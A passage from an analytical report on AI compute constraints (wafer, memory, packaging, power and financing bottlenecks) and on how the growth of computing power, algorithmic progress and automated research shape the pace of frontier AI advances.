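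The main reason for caution is size, since training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes only 3 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/17,000 of Grok 4's compute. If Google's settings worked for Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model, each site would send 1/24 of the model per step while it kept computing, and the links would need about 10 terabits per second instead of 6,000. Nobody has shown that the weights of 23 copies of a model that size can drift apart for 24 steps without a loss of quality.

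DiLoCo also leaves most of the latency wall in place, because each site still has to take its steps in order, with the usual delays between its chips. Adding sites shortens the run only as long as averaging in another site's work improves the model, a limit much like the one on batch size.

The low bandwidth requirement also allows training over the public internet. Epoch AI finds that such runs are growing about 20-fold a year but thinks their organisers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

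### Does reinforcement learning loosen the limit?

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts often takes most of the computing. Separate copies of the model can generate them without exchanging anything, so this work is easier to spread over several sites than training on text.

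Each copy needs fresh parameters from time to time. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits per parameter, takes up 8 terabits, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can deliver in 80 seconds. The attempts travel back as text, which takes up very little space. Sites that generate attempts can therefore use far slower links than sites that exchange gradients every few seconds, though the chips that update the model still need a fast network.

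Reinforcement learning has a latency problem of its own, because a model writes each attempt one token at a time. An attempt of 100,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second takes about 17 minutes. If every update waits for new attempts, a 90-day run can make only about 7,800 updates, however many copies of the model are running. More copies allow more attempts per update, but at some point extra attempts improve each update very little, as with oversized batches. Developers can avoid part of the wait by using attempts from a slightly older version of the model, at some risk to quality. Faster generation shortens the wait more directly. At 860 tokens per second, the ideal rate calculated earlier for DeepSeek-V3 on a 72-chip group, the same attempt takes about two minutes.

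### Do links bind now?

Chip supply still limits the size of a training run more than communication does. A run at the 2024 communication limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 3.3 million H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s for all its work. SpaceX's Colossus 2, a single cluster, could do 8.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost half the limit, if its 550,000 GPUs are all GB300s and spend 90 days on one 8-bit run at 40% utilisation.

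But that limit assumed eight-GPU servers and slowly growing batches, and developers have since moved to larger groups of GPUs and larger batches. If training can now stay efficient up to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the figure for H100s all connected by NVLink, the largest runs would reach that size around autumn 2029, assuming they grow five-fold a year. Until then, networks mainly raise developers' costs and reduce utilisation somewhat, and a shortage of lasers could delay a cluster long before latency limits the runs on it.

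Developers may also run out of money before they reach the communication limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

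## Would rival chips or more packaging add to total compute?

A rival chip that uses the same memory and wafers as Nvidia's mostly moves computing power from one owner to another. It raises the world's total compute only if it gets more work out of the scarcest input, avoids that input, or leads suppliers to expand capacity. More packaging lines would add little on their own in late 2026, because memory and N3 wafers would run out first.

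### What a wafer or a gigabyte of memory yields

Chiam and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for phones in 2026, about 109,000 wafers, could make 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7s. That is 6.4 Rubins or 13.7 TPUs per wafer. The table combines these counts with the makers' figures for peak 8-bit rate and memory size.

| | Rubin | TPU v7 | TPU v7 ÷ Rubin |
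|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per N3 wafer | 6.4 | 13.7 | 2.1 |
| Peak 8-bit rate per chip (petaFLOP/s) | 17.5 | 4.6 | 0.26 |
| Peak rate per wafer (petaFLOP/s) | 112 | 63 | 0.56 |
| HBM per chip (GB) | 288 | 192 | 0.67 |
| Peak rate per GB of HBM (teraFLOP/s) | 61 | 24 | 0.39 |
| HBM for all the chips (million GB) | 202 | 288 | 1.4 |

On paper, Rubin makes better use of both inputs. The 1.5 million TPUs would need 43% more memory than the Rubins and do 44% less arithmetic. But the gap in arithmetic depends on the number format. Patel puts Rubin's 16-bit rate at roughly 5 petaFLOP/s. If TPU v7 runs at half its 8-bit speed at 16 bits, a wafer of either chip would do the same amount of 16-bit arithmetic.

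Measured training speeds favour the TPU more than peak rates do. In MLPerf's November 2026 round, Rubin was 1.4 to 2 times as fast as Nvidia's GB300, and TPU v7 took 11% longer than the GB300 on DeepSeek-V3. A Rubin is therefore about 1.6 to 2.2 times as fast as a TPU v7 in training, compared with 3.8 times at peak rates. A wafer yields 2.1 times as many TPUs as Rubins, so the TPUs from one wafer can do between 4% less and 38% more training than the Rubins could. But each gigabyte of HBM supports 3% to 32% less training in a TPU than in a Rubin. TPUs are probably the better choice if N3 wafers are the scarce input, and Rubins are better if memory is.

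The wafer counts are less certain than the memory sizes. A wafer has room for around 30 pairs of Rubin-sized dies, enough for almost five times the 6.4 GPUs in the estimate. Defects explain some of the difference. Chiam and colleagues probably also counted wafers for the CPUs, switches and network chips in each Rubin rack. If they counted fewer supporting chips for the TPU, the comparison covers whole systems rather than accelerators alone.

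Other designs use different processes, so the choice between them can also change with the shortage.

| Chip | Process for compute dies | Peak 8-bit rate (petaFLOP/s) | HBM (GB) | TeraFLOP/s per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI450X | N2 | 20 | 288 | 69 |
| Nvidia Rubin | N3 | 17.5 | 288 | 61 |
| AMD MI455X | N2 | 20 | 432 | 46 |
| Google TPU v7 | N3 | 4.6 | 192 | 24 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 5 nm family | 5 | 288 | 17 |
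| Amazon Trainium3 | N3 | 2.5 | 144 | 17 |

A TPU v7 can do almost 40% more 8-bit arithmetic per gigabyte of HBM than a GB300, so moving memory from GB300s to TPUs would raise the world total while memory is scarce. If N3 is scarce instead, the GB300 is the better choice because its GPU doesn't use N3. AMD's MI450X can do more arithmetic per gigabyte than Rubin, and its compute dies use N2, although some of its other dies still need N3. It is the rival chip most likely to add to total compute if AMD can deliver it in volume and buyers can use its full speed.

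### How suppliers divide what they have

TSMC allocates wafers partly by how early and firmly customers commit, rather than by which chip uses them best. Patel says Nvidia got its large share of N3 by placing non-cancellable orders much earlier than Google or Amazon, possibly with deposits. Some of Google's and Amazon's chips were also running late, which made the companies' forecasts less convincing. TSMC checked whether memory and circuit board makers could supply enough parts to go with the wafers, and Nvidia had already reserved those parts. In the same interview, the host recalled a SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would have over 70% of N3 by 2027, and Patel didn't dispute it.

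Google's orders came later and more suddenly. Patel says its requests for TPU capacity rose several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, largely to supply Anthropic, and that Google had to explain the increase to TSMC. Google then wanted more for itself, but TSMC had almost nothing left for 2026. Patel pieced this together from wafer orders and data-centre contracts, and admits he doesn't know exactly what happened.

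Maruccia, in *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*, cites a report by The Information that TSMC refused requests for more output from both Nvidia and Broadcom, which orders Google's TPUs. Maruccia also reports that Wei told investors TSMC's most advanced lines could meet only a third of demand. That demand probably includes orders customers would drop if they had to pay in advance. But if TSMC is refusing the largest designer as well as its rivals, the wafer shortage is real.

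Chen reported that Amazon's chip unit had won more N3 capacity by September 2026, although Nvidia and Apple still had the largest shares of TSMC's advanced production. Shifting capacity between customers changes who gets the next accelerators but doesn't increase the number of wafers produced.

TSMC reportedly now considers whether its customers can pay for and install what they order. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) describes a credit limit for each customer, based on its balance sheet. A customer that orders more than its limit must pay the excess in cash, and TSMC also considers the progress of the data centres that will use the chips. Taiwan's Commercial Times also reported that some customers must prepay to secure capacity. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. If they are right, a start-up with a better chip could still lose capacity to a richer company.

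Few companies can match Nvidia's spending on future supplies. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia attributes the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. About $203 billion of the total is for the fiscal year ending in January 2028.

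These contracts can take supply from rivals, as when Nvidia reserves memory from an existing factory, or add to total supply, as when Nvidia pays for a new production line. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports agreements worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and investments of billions more at SPIL. The substrate maker Kinsus is to increase the capacity it provides for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. Some of the increase could come from lines that now serve other customers, so total substrate output may grow less.

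Most accelerators end up with a few large buyers whichever company designs them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Patel says Google buys many Nvidia GPUs because it can't get enough TPUs to fill its data centres. If TSMC gave some of Nvidia's wafers to Google, the resulting TPUs might therefore replace GPUs in Google's data centres.

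### Where extra supply could come from

A foundry other than TSMC can add logic dies if it has spare machines. Intel and Samsung are the main candidates. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung will make some of Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips alongside TSMC and has also entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that by July 2026 the shortage was pushing orders to other foundries, packagers and overseas plants. TSMC wants to keep this business. 张 reports that it is in talks to use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, on condition that TSMC runs the plant.

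Older factories might also add compute. Patel's interviewer asked why the industry couldn't design new accelerators for 7-nanometre plants like those that made Nvidia's A100 in 2020, since Blackwell is only about three times as fast as the A100 at 16 bits. Patel thinks this could happen if computing power becomes valuable enough, but he expects such chips to perform much worse than their peak speed suggests. Older processes fit less of the work into each chip, so more data has to cross the slower links between chips and racks. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second inside a chip, around one terabyte a second within a rack and roughly a tenth of that between racks.

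Patel supports this with tests in which Blackwell ran DeepSeek's model about 20 times as fast as Hopper at 100 tokens a second per user. But the two chips use the same family of manufacturing processes, so most of that gain must have come from better design and networking. A new 7-nanometre chip could achieve some of the same gain. The more immediate problem is that it would also need HBM, so it would add nothing to total compute while memory is the binding constraint.

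A chip that stores its model in SRAM avoids the memory shortage but needs far more logic silicon. Holding DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits takes 16 of Cerebras's wafer-sized chips or three Rubins. At 6.4 Rubins per wafer, three take up less than half an N3 wafer, so Cerebras needs more than 30 times as many logic wafers. Those wafers don't come out of the N3 supply, because Cerebras uses a 5-nanometre process. Its chip also answers each user much faster, so such designs add useful inference capacity where speed matters most, but they can't replace HBM chips everywhere.

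Outside packagers also help, but only once there are enough dies and memory stacks for them to join.

High prices should eventually bring more investment. TechSpot reports that foundries have told chip designers to expect wafer prices 10% to more than 20% higher in 2027. Sohail (2026) reports in *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* that TSMC's N3 output had reached a record 175,000 wafers a month by June but was still too low to meet demand. TSMC plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026, and 张 gives an average analyst forecast of $75 billion for 2027. A new factory takes two to three years to build, so most of that money won't produce chips until 2029 or later.

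Nvidia's rivals could speed up this investment by making demand look more reliable. Patel says each company in the supply chain builds a little less than its customers ask for because it doesn't fully believe their forecasts. Large prepaid orders from Google, Amazon and AMD as well as Nvidia would reduce the risk for a memory maker considering a new factory. Forecasts alone would reassure it less, because several chip designers may be counting on sales to the same future data centre.

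### What competition does to prices

Rival chips can save a buyer money even if it never installs one. OpenAI reportedly negotiated a 30% discount from Nvidia because TPUs gave it an alternative, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs*. Neither company appears to have confirmed the figure, and a discount can come as investment or other benefits instead of a lower price per chip.

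With a 30% discount, the same budget pays for 43% more chips, if Nvidia has them to sell. When it is sold out, OpenAI's extra chips come from other customers' orders. The discount gives Nvidia little reason to produce less. Its gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, so a chip that sells for $100 costs it about $25. At $70, the margin would still be 64%.

Competition hasn't forced Nvidia to make a general price cut. The company plans new prices for its next fiscal year to help cover higher component costs, which it has so far absorbed on orders it had already accepted. When an analyst asked on the November results call whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against custom chips, Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, largely avoided the question, according to Tom's Hardware.

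Rental prices are a better test of whether rival chips have eased the shortage. Patel estimates that an H100 costs $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. If newer chips were plentiful, he would expect its rental price to fall from $2 an hour in 2024 to about $1 in 2026. Instead, by March 2026 he had seen AI labs sign two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour. Google and Amazon were already producing their own chips in large numbers, but demand had grown faster than total chip output.

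### Three scenarios

Suppose the year's supply of memory is enough for 100 units of computing power, N3 wafers for 105 and packaging for 115. These numbers are invented, but their order matches the evidence for late 2026.

| Scenario | Memory allows | N3 allows | Packaging allows | World output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 105 | 115 | 100 |
| Rival reaches parity and uses inputs equally well | 100 | 105 | 115 | 100 |
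| Rival gets 30% more from each gigabyte | 104.5 | 105 | 115 | 104.5 |
| Rival gets 30% less from each gigabyte | 95.5 | 105 | 115 | 95.5 |
| Packaging doubles alone | 100 | 105 | 230 | 100 |
| All three inputs rise by half | 150 | 157.5 | 172.5 | 150 |

**A rival reaches parity on the same suppliers.** In the three rival cases, the new chip takes 15% of the world's memory from Nvidia and does as much work per wafer and per package as Nvidia's. If it also does as much per gigabyte, its owners gain 15 units and Nvidia's customers lose 15, so total compute doesn't change. If it does 30% more or less per gigabyte, the total rises or falls by 4.5 units. TPU v7 could be close to the 30% less case when it takes memory from Rubin, since the benchmark calculation put it 3% to 32% behind Rubin per gigabyte.

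If only packaging capacity doubles, world output stays at 100. A few designers might still benefit if they already have dies and memory waiting to be packaged. The new lines would be useful later if memory and N3 both grow by more than about 15%, because existing packaging would otherwise become the limit.

**If packaging, memory and logic all rise**, output grows by half. Increasing memory by half without the other two would add only 5 units before N3 logic capacity ran out, and increasing both memory and N3 would add 15. The other 35 units require all three to expand together. Competition between chip designers doesn't ensure that, because each input comes from different companies with different construction schedules.

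### Could buyers power and house the extra chips?

Patel expected the United States to add 20 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, counting only the power drawn by the servers themselves. Cooling and losses add 20% to 30%. If generators run at 90% of their rating and the grid keeps a 20% reserve, those servers would need about 33 gigawatts of generating capacity. Increasing the number of chips by half would raise that to about 50 gigawatts.

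Patel thinks the country can supply this. Data centres take less than a year to build, far less than a chip factory, and Amazon has finished some in eight months. Only three companies make the most efficient large gas turbines, but SemiAnalysis tracks 16 makers of gas-powered equipment, including ship engines and converted aircraft engines, which have hundreds of gigawatts of orders for data centres. These alternatives cost more, but buyers can afford them because doubling the price of power would raise the cost of an H100 only from $1.40 to about $1.50 an hour.

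Patel also thinks the existing grid could supply more power to data centres. It has extra capacity for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and if batteries and backup plants covered those hours, roughly 200 gigawatts could go to data centres. He concedes that getting regulators to allow this won't be easy.

TSMC reached a similar conclusion about the near term. In June 2026, Wei said "we are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In October, TSMC said it had checked data-centre construction, electricity and customers' finances, and that demand still exceeded supply. It expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). TSMC benefits when investors believe this, but it would suffer badly if it built factories for chips that nobody could switch on.

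The evidence on construction is less reassuring. In June, builders had started work on only half of the US data centres due to open in 2026, according to ServerNews, citing The Register. Even at Amazon's fastest pace, a site where work hadn't started by then would open in 2027. The count may exaggerate the delay, because companies never build some of the projects they announce, and it treats large and small sites alike. But Patel also says data-centre delays have kept some cloud companies from delivering all the capacity they promised.

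Labour could be a harder limit than electricity. OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers at its peak, according to Patel's interviewer. At that rate, building 20 gigawatts at once would need about 83,000 people, and 30 gigawatts about 125,000. The United States has around 800,000 electricians, and many of them have other work. Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint" but expects builders to need fewer people on site as factories in Asia deliver whole rows of servers with power and cooling already connected.

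The two sides disagree partly because one is describing individual sites and the other the world total. A shortage of power or workers delays a particular site and may leave its owner with chips in storage. Another buyer with a finished building can use the chips instead, including in countries such as Malaysia and India, where construction is speeding up. Electricity would limit the world total only if most buyers lacked the power to run their chips.

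The high rents for H100s in early 2026 suggest that power wasn't a tighter limit than chips. Patel's wafer estimate and the count of 6.4 Rubins per wafer imply that each Rubin, with its share of the rack, needs about 2.8 kilowatts. That is roughly twice what an H100 system needs per chip, for almost nine times the peak 8-bit speed. If chips were plentiful and power scarce, owners would replace their H100s with Rubins, and H100 rents would fall. But these rents date from before Rubin shipped in volume, and the balance between chips and power could change if chip output grew by half.

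### Could they pay for them?

At Patel's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost about $1 trillion and 30 gigawatts about $1.5 trillion. In March 2026, the forecast capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for the year was about $600 billion, some of it for later years, such as Google's deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. The laboratories that rent the chips would need another $100 billion to $130 billion a year for the extra 10 gigawatts, at $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt.

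Investors have doubts about this spending. 박 reported that Asian chip shares fell in October on worries about financing, interest rates and calls to slow AI development. Patel recalls that suppliers refused to sign contracts with OpenAI for about four months because they thought it couldn't pay. They changed their minds after OpenAI raised $110 billion.

Nvidia now uses its own credit to get data centres built. It has guaranteed up to $105 billion for a 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026). Each guarantee starts only when a building is ready and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. The first is due to start in the fiscal year ending January 2029. Nvidia has paid nothing so far. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, says land, power and building shells will be a priority in future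 financing deals. Nvidia would have little reason to take on this risk if OpenAI could easily get the same terms alone.

These guarantees make the industry's finances more connected. If OpenAI's revenue fell short, Nvidia could lose a customer and have to pay that customer's rent at the same time. Several such failures at once would reduce demand for chips just as new factories opened.

For now, lack of money mainly changes who gets the chips. If one cloud company can't meet TSMC's credit limit, another takes its wafers and world output stays the same. Lack of money reduces total output only when no other buyer is waiting, and in November Kress still reported that demand for Nvidia's products exceeded supply.

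## How much faster would frontier AI advance with more chips?

If every developer had 50% more computing power, frontier models would probably reach a given level of ability two to four months sooner. A lasting change in the growth rate of computing power would matter much more, because the gain or loss would grow every year. These estimates assume that people still direct most AI research. If AI systems could do the research themselves, progress might depend less on chips, but the evidence is mixed.

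### Where the chips go

AI developers use their chips to serve customers, run experiments, do reinforcement learning and train the final versions of their models. The table splits their compute spending between serving customers and everything else. The 2024 figures for OpenAI combine two estimates, and Epoch AI worked out the even split for 2025 from reported figures. Tom's Hardware calculated Anthropic's split from the company's filing, which leaves out a few per cent for free access to Claude. The last row comes from the *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025.

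| Developer and period | Serving customers | Research, training and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 26% | about 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | up to 44% | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | up to 27% | at least 66% |
| Leading developer in 2027 (projected) | about 20% | about 80% |

Research may have taken more than half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports leaked accounts in which OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for research and development and had a total cost of revenue of $7.5 billion. If both sums were entirely for compute, research took nearly 60% of the total. But the accounts may record the cost of serving free users elsewhere, which would bring the split closer to even.

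Final training runs, which produce the models that customers use, take a small part of the research budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts them at 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The shares were higher at two Chinese developers, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. Experiments usually keep chips less busy than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

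A bigger research budget doesn't always lead to a bigger final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute was expected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, yet GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have enough time to scale up the later stages of training, which include reinforcement learning. No large developer publishes how much it spends on reinforcement learning alone.

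Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how a developer uses additional chips. Its compute spending rose by $6.6 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. About 70% of the increase went to training, research and internal use, and about 20% to paying customers. Anthropic chose this split even though it says customers wanted more than it could supply.

### Why a shortage slows research

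At 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have done the arithmetic for Grok 4, the largest known training run, in a little over four days. OpenAI therefore had easily enough chips for a run of that size, but it had to ration computing for all the work that comes before one.

A developer with 100 units of compute might use 50 for customers, 45 for experiments and 5 for final runs. If customers then need 60 units and the final runs go ahead as planned, only 35 are left for experiments, a cut of 22%. Researchers have to wait longer for results, test fewer ideas or test them on smaller models, where the results are less reliable. If the developer instead gained ten units on top of the original 100 and used them all for experiments, compute for experiments would rise by 22%.

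Some of any new chip supply would go to customers whom developers now limit or refuse, because serving them is lucrative. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve paying customers, so each dollar of that compute brought in almost $7. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them.

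Researchers' own use of AI is growing even faster. Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from about $150 a day in June to $600 in late August. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives a doubling time of roughly a month. These figures are at customer prices, so the cost to OpenAI is lower. At $600 a day, 1,000 researchers working 250 days a year would use $150 million, or 0.3% of the $50 billion OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026. Six more doublings would raise the total to almost $10 billion.

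Agents also need monitoring, which OpenAI estimated takes about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, according to The Rundown AI. The more research its agents do, the more chips OpenAI needs to monitor them.

### A model of slower compute growth

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a professional takes, that the model completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect it to compute with two equations:

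time horizon = F(A × C)

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

*C* is training compute, *E* is compute for experiments, and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with less compute. The function *F* turns these into a time horizon. A positive β means each further percentage gain in *A* is harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help.

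After a while, *A* grows at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments grow at the same rate, then

growth of time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute,

where *s* is the effect of training compute alone. All growth rates here are logarithmic, so growth of 4× a year is twice as fast as growth of 2×. The model's main result is that halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon.

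Whitfill and colleagues estimated *s* from small and large versions of the open models Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family share their algorithms. The estimate is 0.454, so doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by 37%. A single slope explains 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after adjusting for how well each model's size matched its training data.

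They then applied the model to OpenAI's September 2025 spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The table shows how much later each milestone arrives than it would if the old growth rate continued.

| Length of task | Reliability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |
| One week, with falling returns to compute | 50% | 7 years |

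Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. The last row allows for a slight flattening in the data for the largest models. Two model families are too few to show whether the flattening is real, but allowing for it changes the estimate by five years.

The dates are based on data up to 2025 and on a forecast that OpenAI may have revised, so the delays are more useful than the calendar years. The time horizon is also an uncertain measure. METR's method uses 228 tasks, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) criticises how METR fits a curve to the results and proposes other statistical models.

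The most important assumption is that experiments, rather than researchers, limit algorithmic progress. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they deliberately exclude the possibility that AI systems doing research make up for missing chips.

### Do better algorithms need more compute?

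Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of 3× a year for the first stage of training, and 3.5× and 10× a year for the whole process. The 3.5× estimate comes from Whitfill and colleagues, whose 95% confidence interval runs from about 2× to 37×.

Some algorithmic progress may be a by-product of having more chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360×, of which 1,309× came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer and from training models on more data for their size. All other improvements combined gave only about 2.6×.

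Both of these changes save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. As budgets grew, measured efficiency would therefore have risen even in years when nobody had a new idea. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where *T* is training compute. Once *A* is larger than *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips, and capability grows with the square of training compute.

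Another explanation they offer is that developers, expecting more compute each year, looked for algorithms that work well at large scale. If developers expected a long shortage, they might look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do. Past data can't settle this, because leading developers have never had to work for long with a fixed supply of chips.

### How long would slower growth delay a given capability?

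If a leading developer's compute grows 4× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3×, effective compute (the product of the two) grows 12× a year. At that rate, a capability three years away needs 1,728 (12³) times as much effective compute as today's models.

If compute growth falls to 2.5× and algorithms improve as before, effective compute grows 7.5× a year. Reaching the target takes

ln 1,728 ÷ ln 7.5 = 3.7 years.

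If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion, its growth falls from 3× to about 2.1× a year. Reaching the target then takes ln 4 ÷ ln 2.5 = 1.51 times as long, or 4.5 years.

| Time to the capability at the old rate | Delay if algorithms are unaffected | Delay if algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 months | 6 months |
| 3 years | 8 months | 18 months |
| 5 years | 14 months | 31 months |

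In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes human researchers, the three-year target is delayed by about 15 months. Their numbers are therefore much closer to the last column than to the one before it. If algorithmic progress is 10× a year and the slowdown doesn't affect it, the delay is only about five months.

A one-time increase in chip supply lets a developer reach every later milestone earlier by the same amount. With 50% more compute, the gain is ln 1.5 ÷ ln 12 of a year, or two months, if algorithms improve as before. If experiments grow too and algorithmic progress responds in full, the gain is ln 1.5 ÷ ln 4 of a year, or three and a half months. Doubling compute gains three to six months. The developer pulls further ahead of the old trend only if supply also keeps growing faster than before.

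### Could AI researchers do without more chips?

If AI systems take over research, a developer could have the equivalent of a hundred times as many researchers without a hundred times as many chips for experiments. What that would achieve depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. In the standard formula, with equal weights for compute *K* and labour *L*,

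research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The table shows how much research effort rises when labour increases and compute for experiments stays the same.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and adding more AI researchers continues to increase progress. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of chips caps research effort however many researchers there are.

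Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, one can probably substitute easily for the other. This method gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

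They then assumed that only the number of experiments close in size to the largest models matters. These experiments got more expensive as models grew, even though each operation got cheaper. On that assumption, σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically distinguishable from zero. Depending on the assumption, the same 27 observations suggest either that AI researchers could largely replace chips or that they couldn't replace them at all.

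The data aren't good enough to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for research compute was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this assumption forces the number of near-frontier experiments to be constant. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on everything other than final training runs as on the runs themselves. Using the wrong ratio would matter only if the true ratio varied, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

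Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that a fixed supply of chips need not stop automated research early on. AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. More efficient algorithms would also reduce the compute each experiment needs.

Whitfill and Wu's second approach includes a counterargument to the last point. Efficiency gains reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also raise the effective size of the frontier model that the experiments have to imitate, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. This argument fails if AI systems are better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, because a researcher who can rely on tests at a thousandth of full scale can run a thousand times as many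 with the same compute.

Even if labour can replace compute, the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI adds researchers. Economists summarise this with *r*, which equals λ/β in the earlier equations. If labour replaces compute easily, progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips when *r* is above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, whereas Whitfill and colleagues use 0.95 for OpenAI.

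In the intermediate case, where σ equals 1, only labour's share of the research effort matters. Whitfill and colleagues put that share at 67%, so *r* would have to exceed 1.5. The published estimates fall both above and below that value. Some theoretical work does not address compute bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, explicitly sets them aside and models when AI labour can replace human labour.

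### Is research already accelerating itself?

Cunningham and colleagues take a more direct approach. They ask whether better models speed up research enough for progress to accelerate with no additional chips or people. This happens if

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability from better algorithms > 1.

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The last factor is about 6.5 when capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The middle factor must therefore be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

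Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. The benefit was close to zero in early 2025, and Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since then, so a fourfold increase works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and coding is only part of research, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

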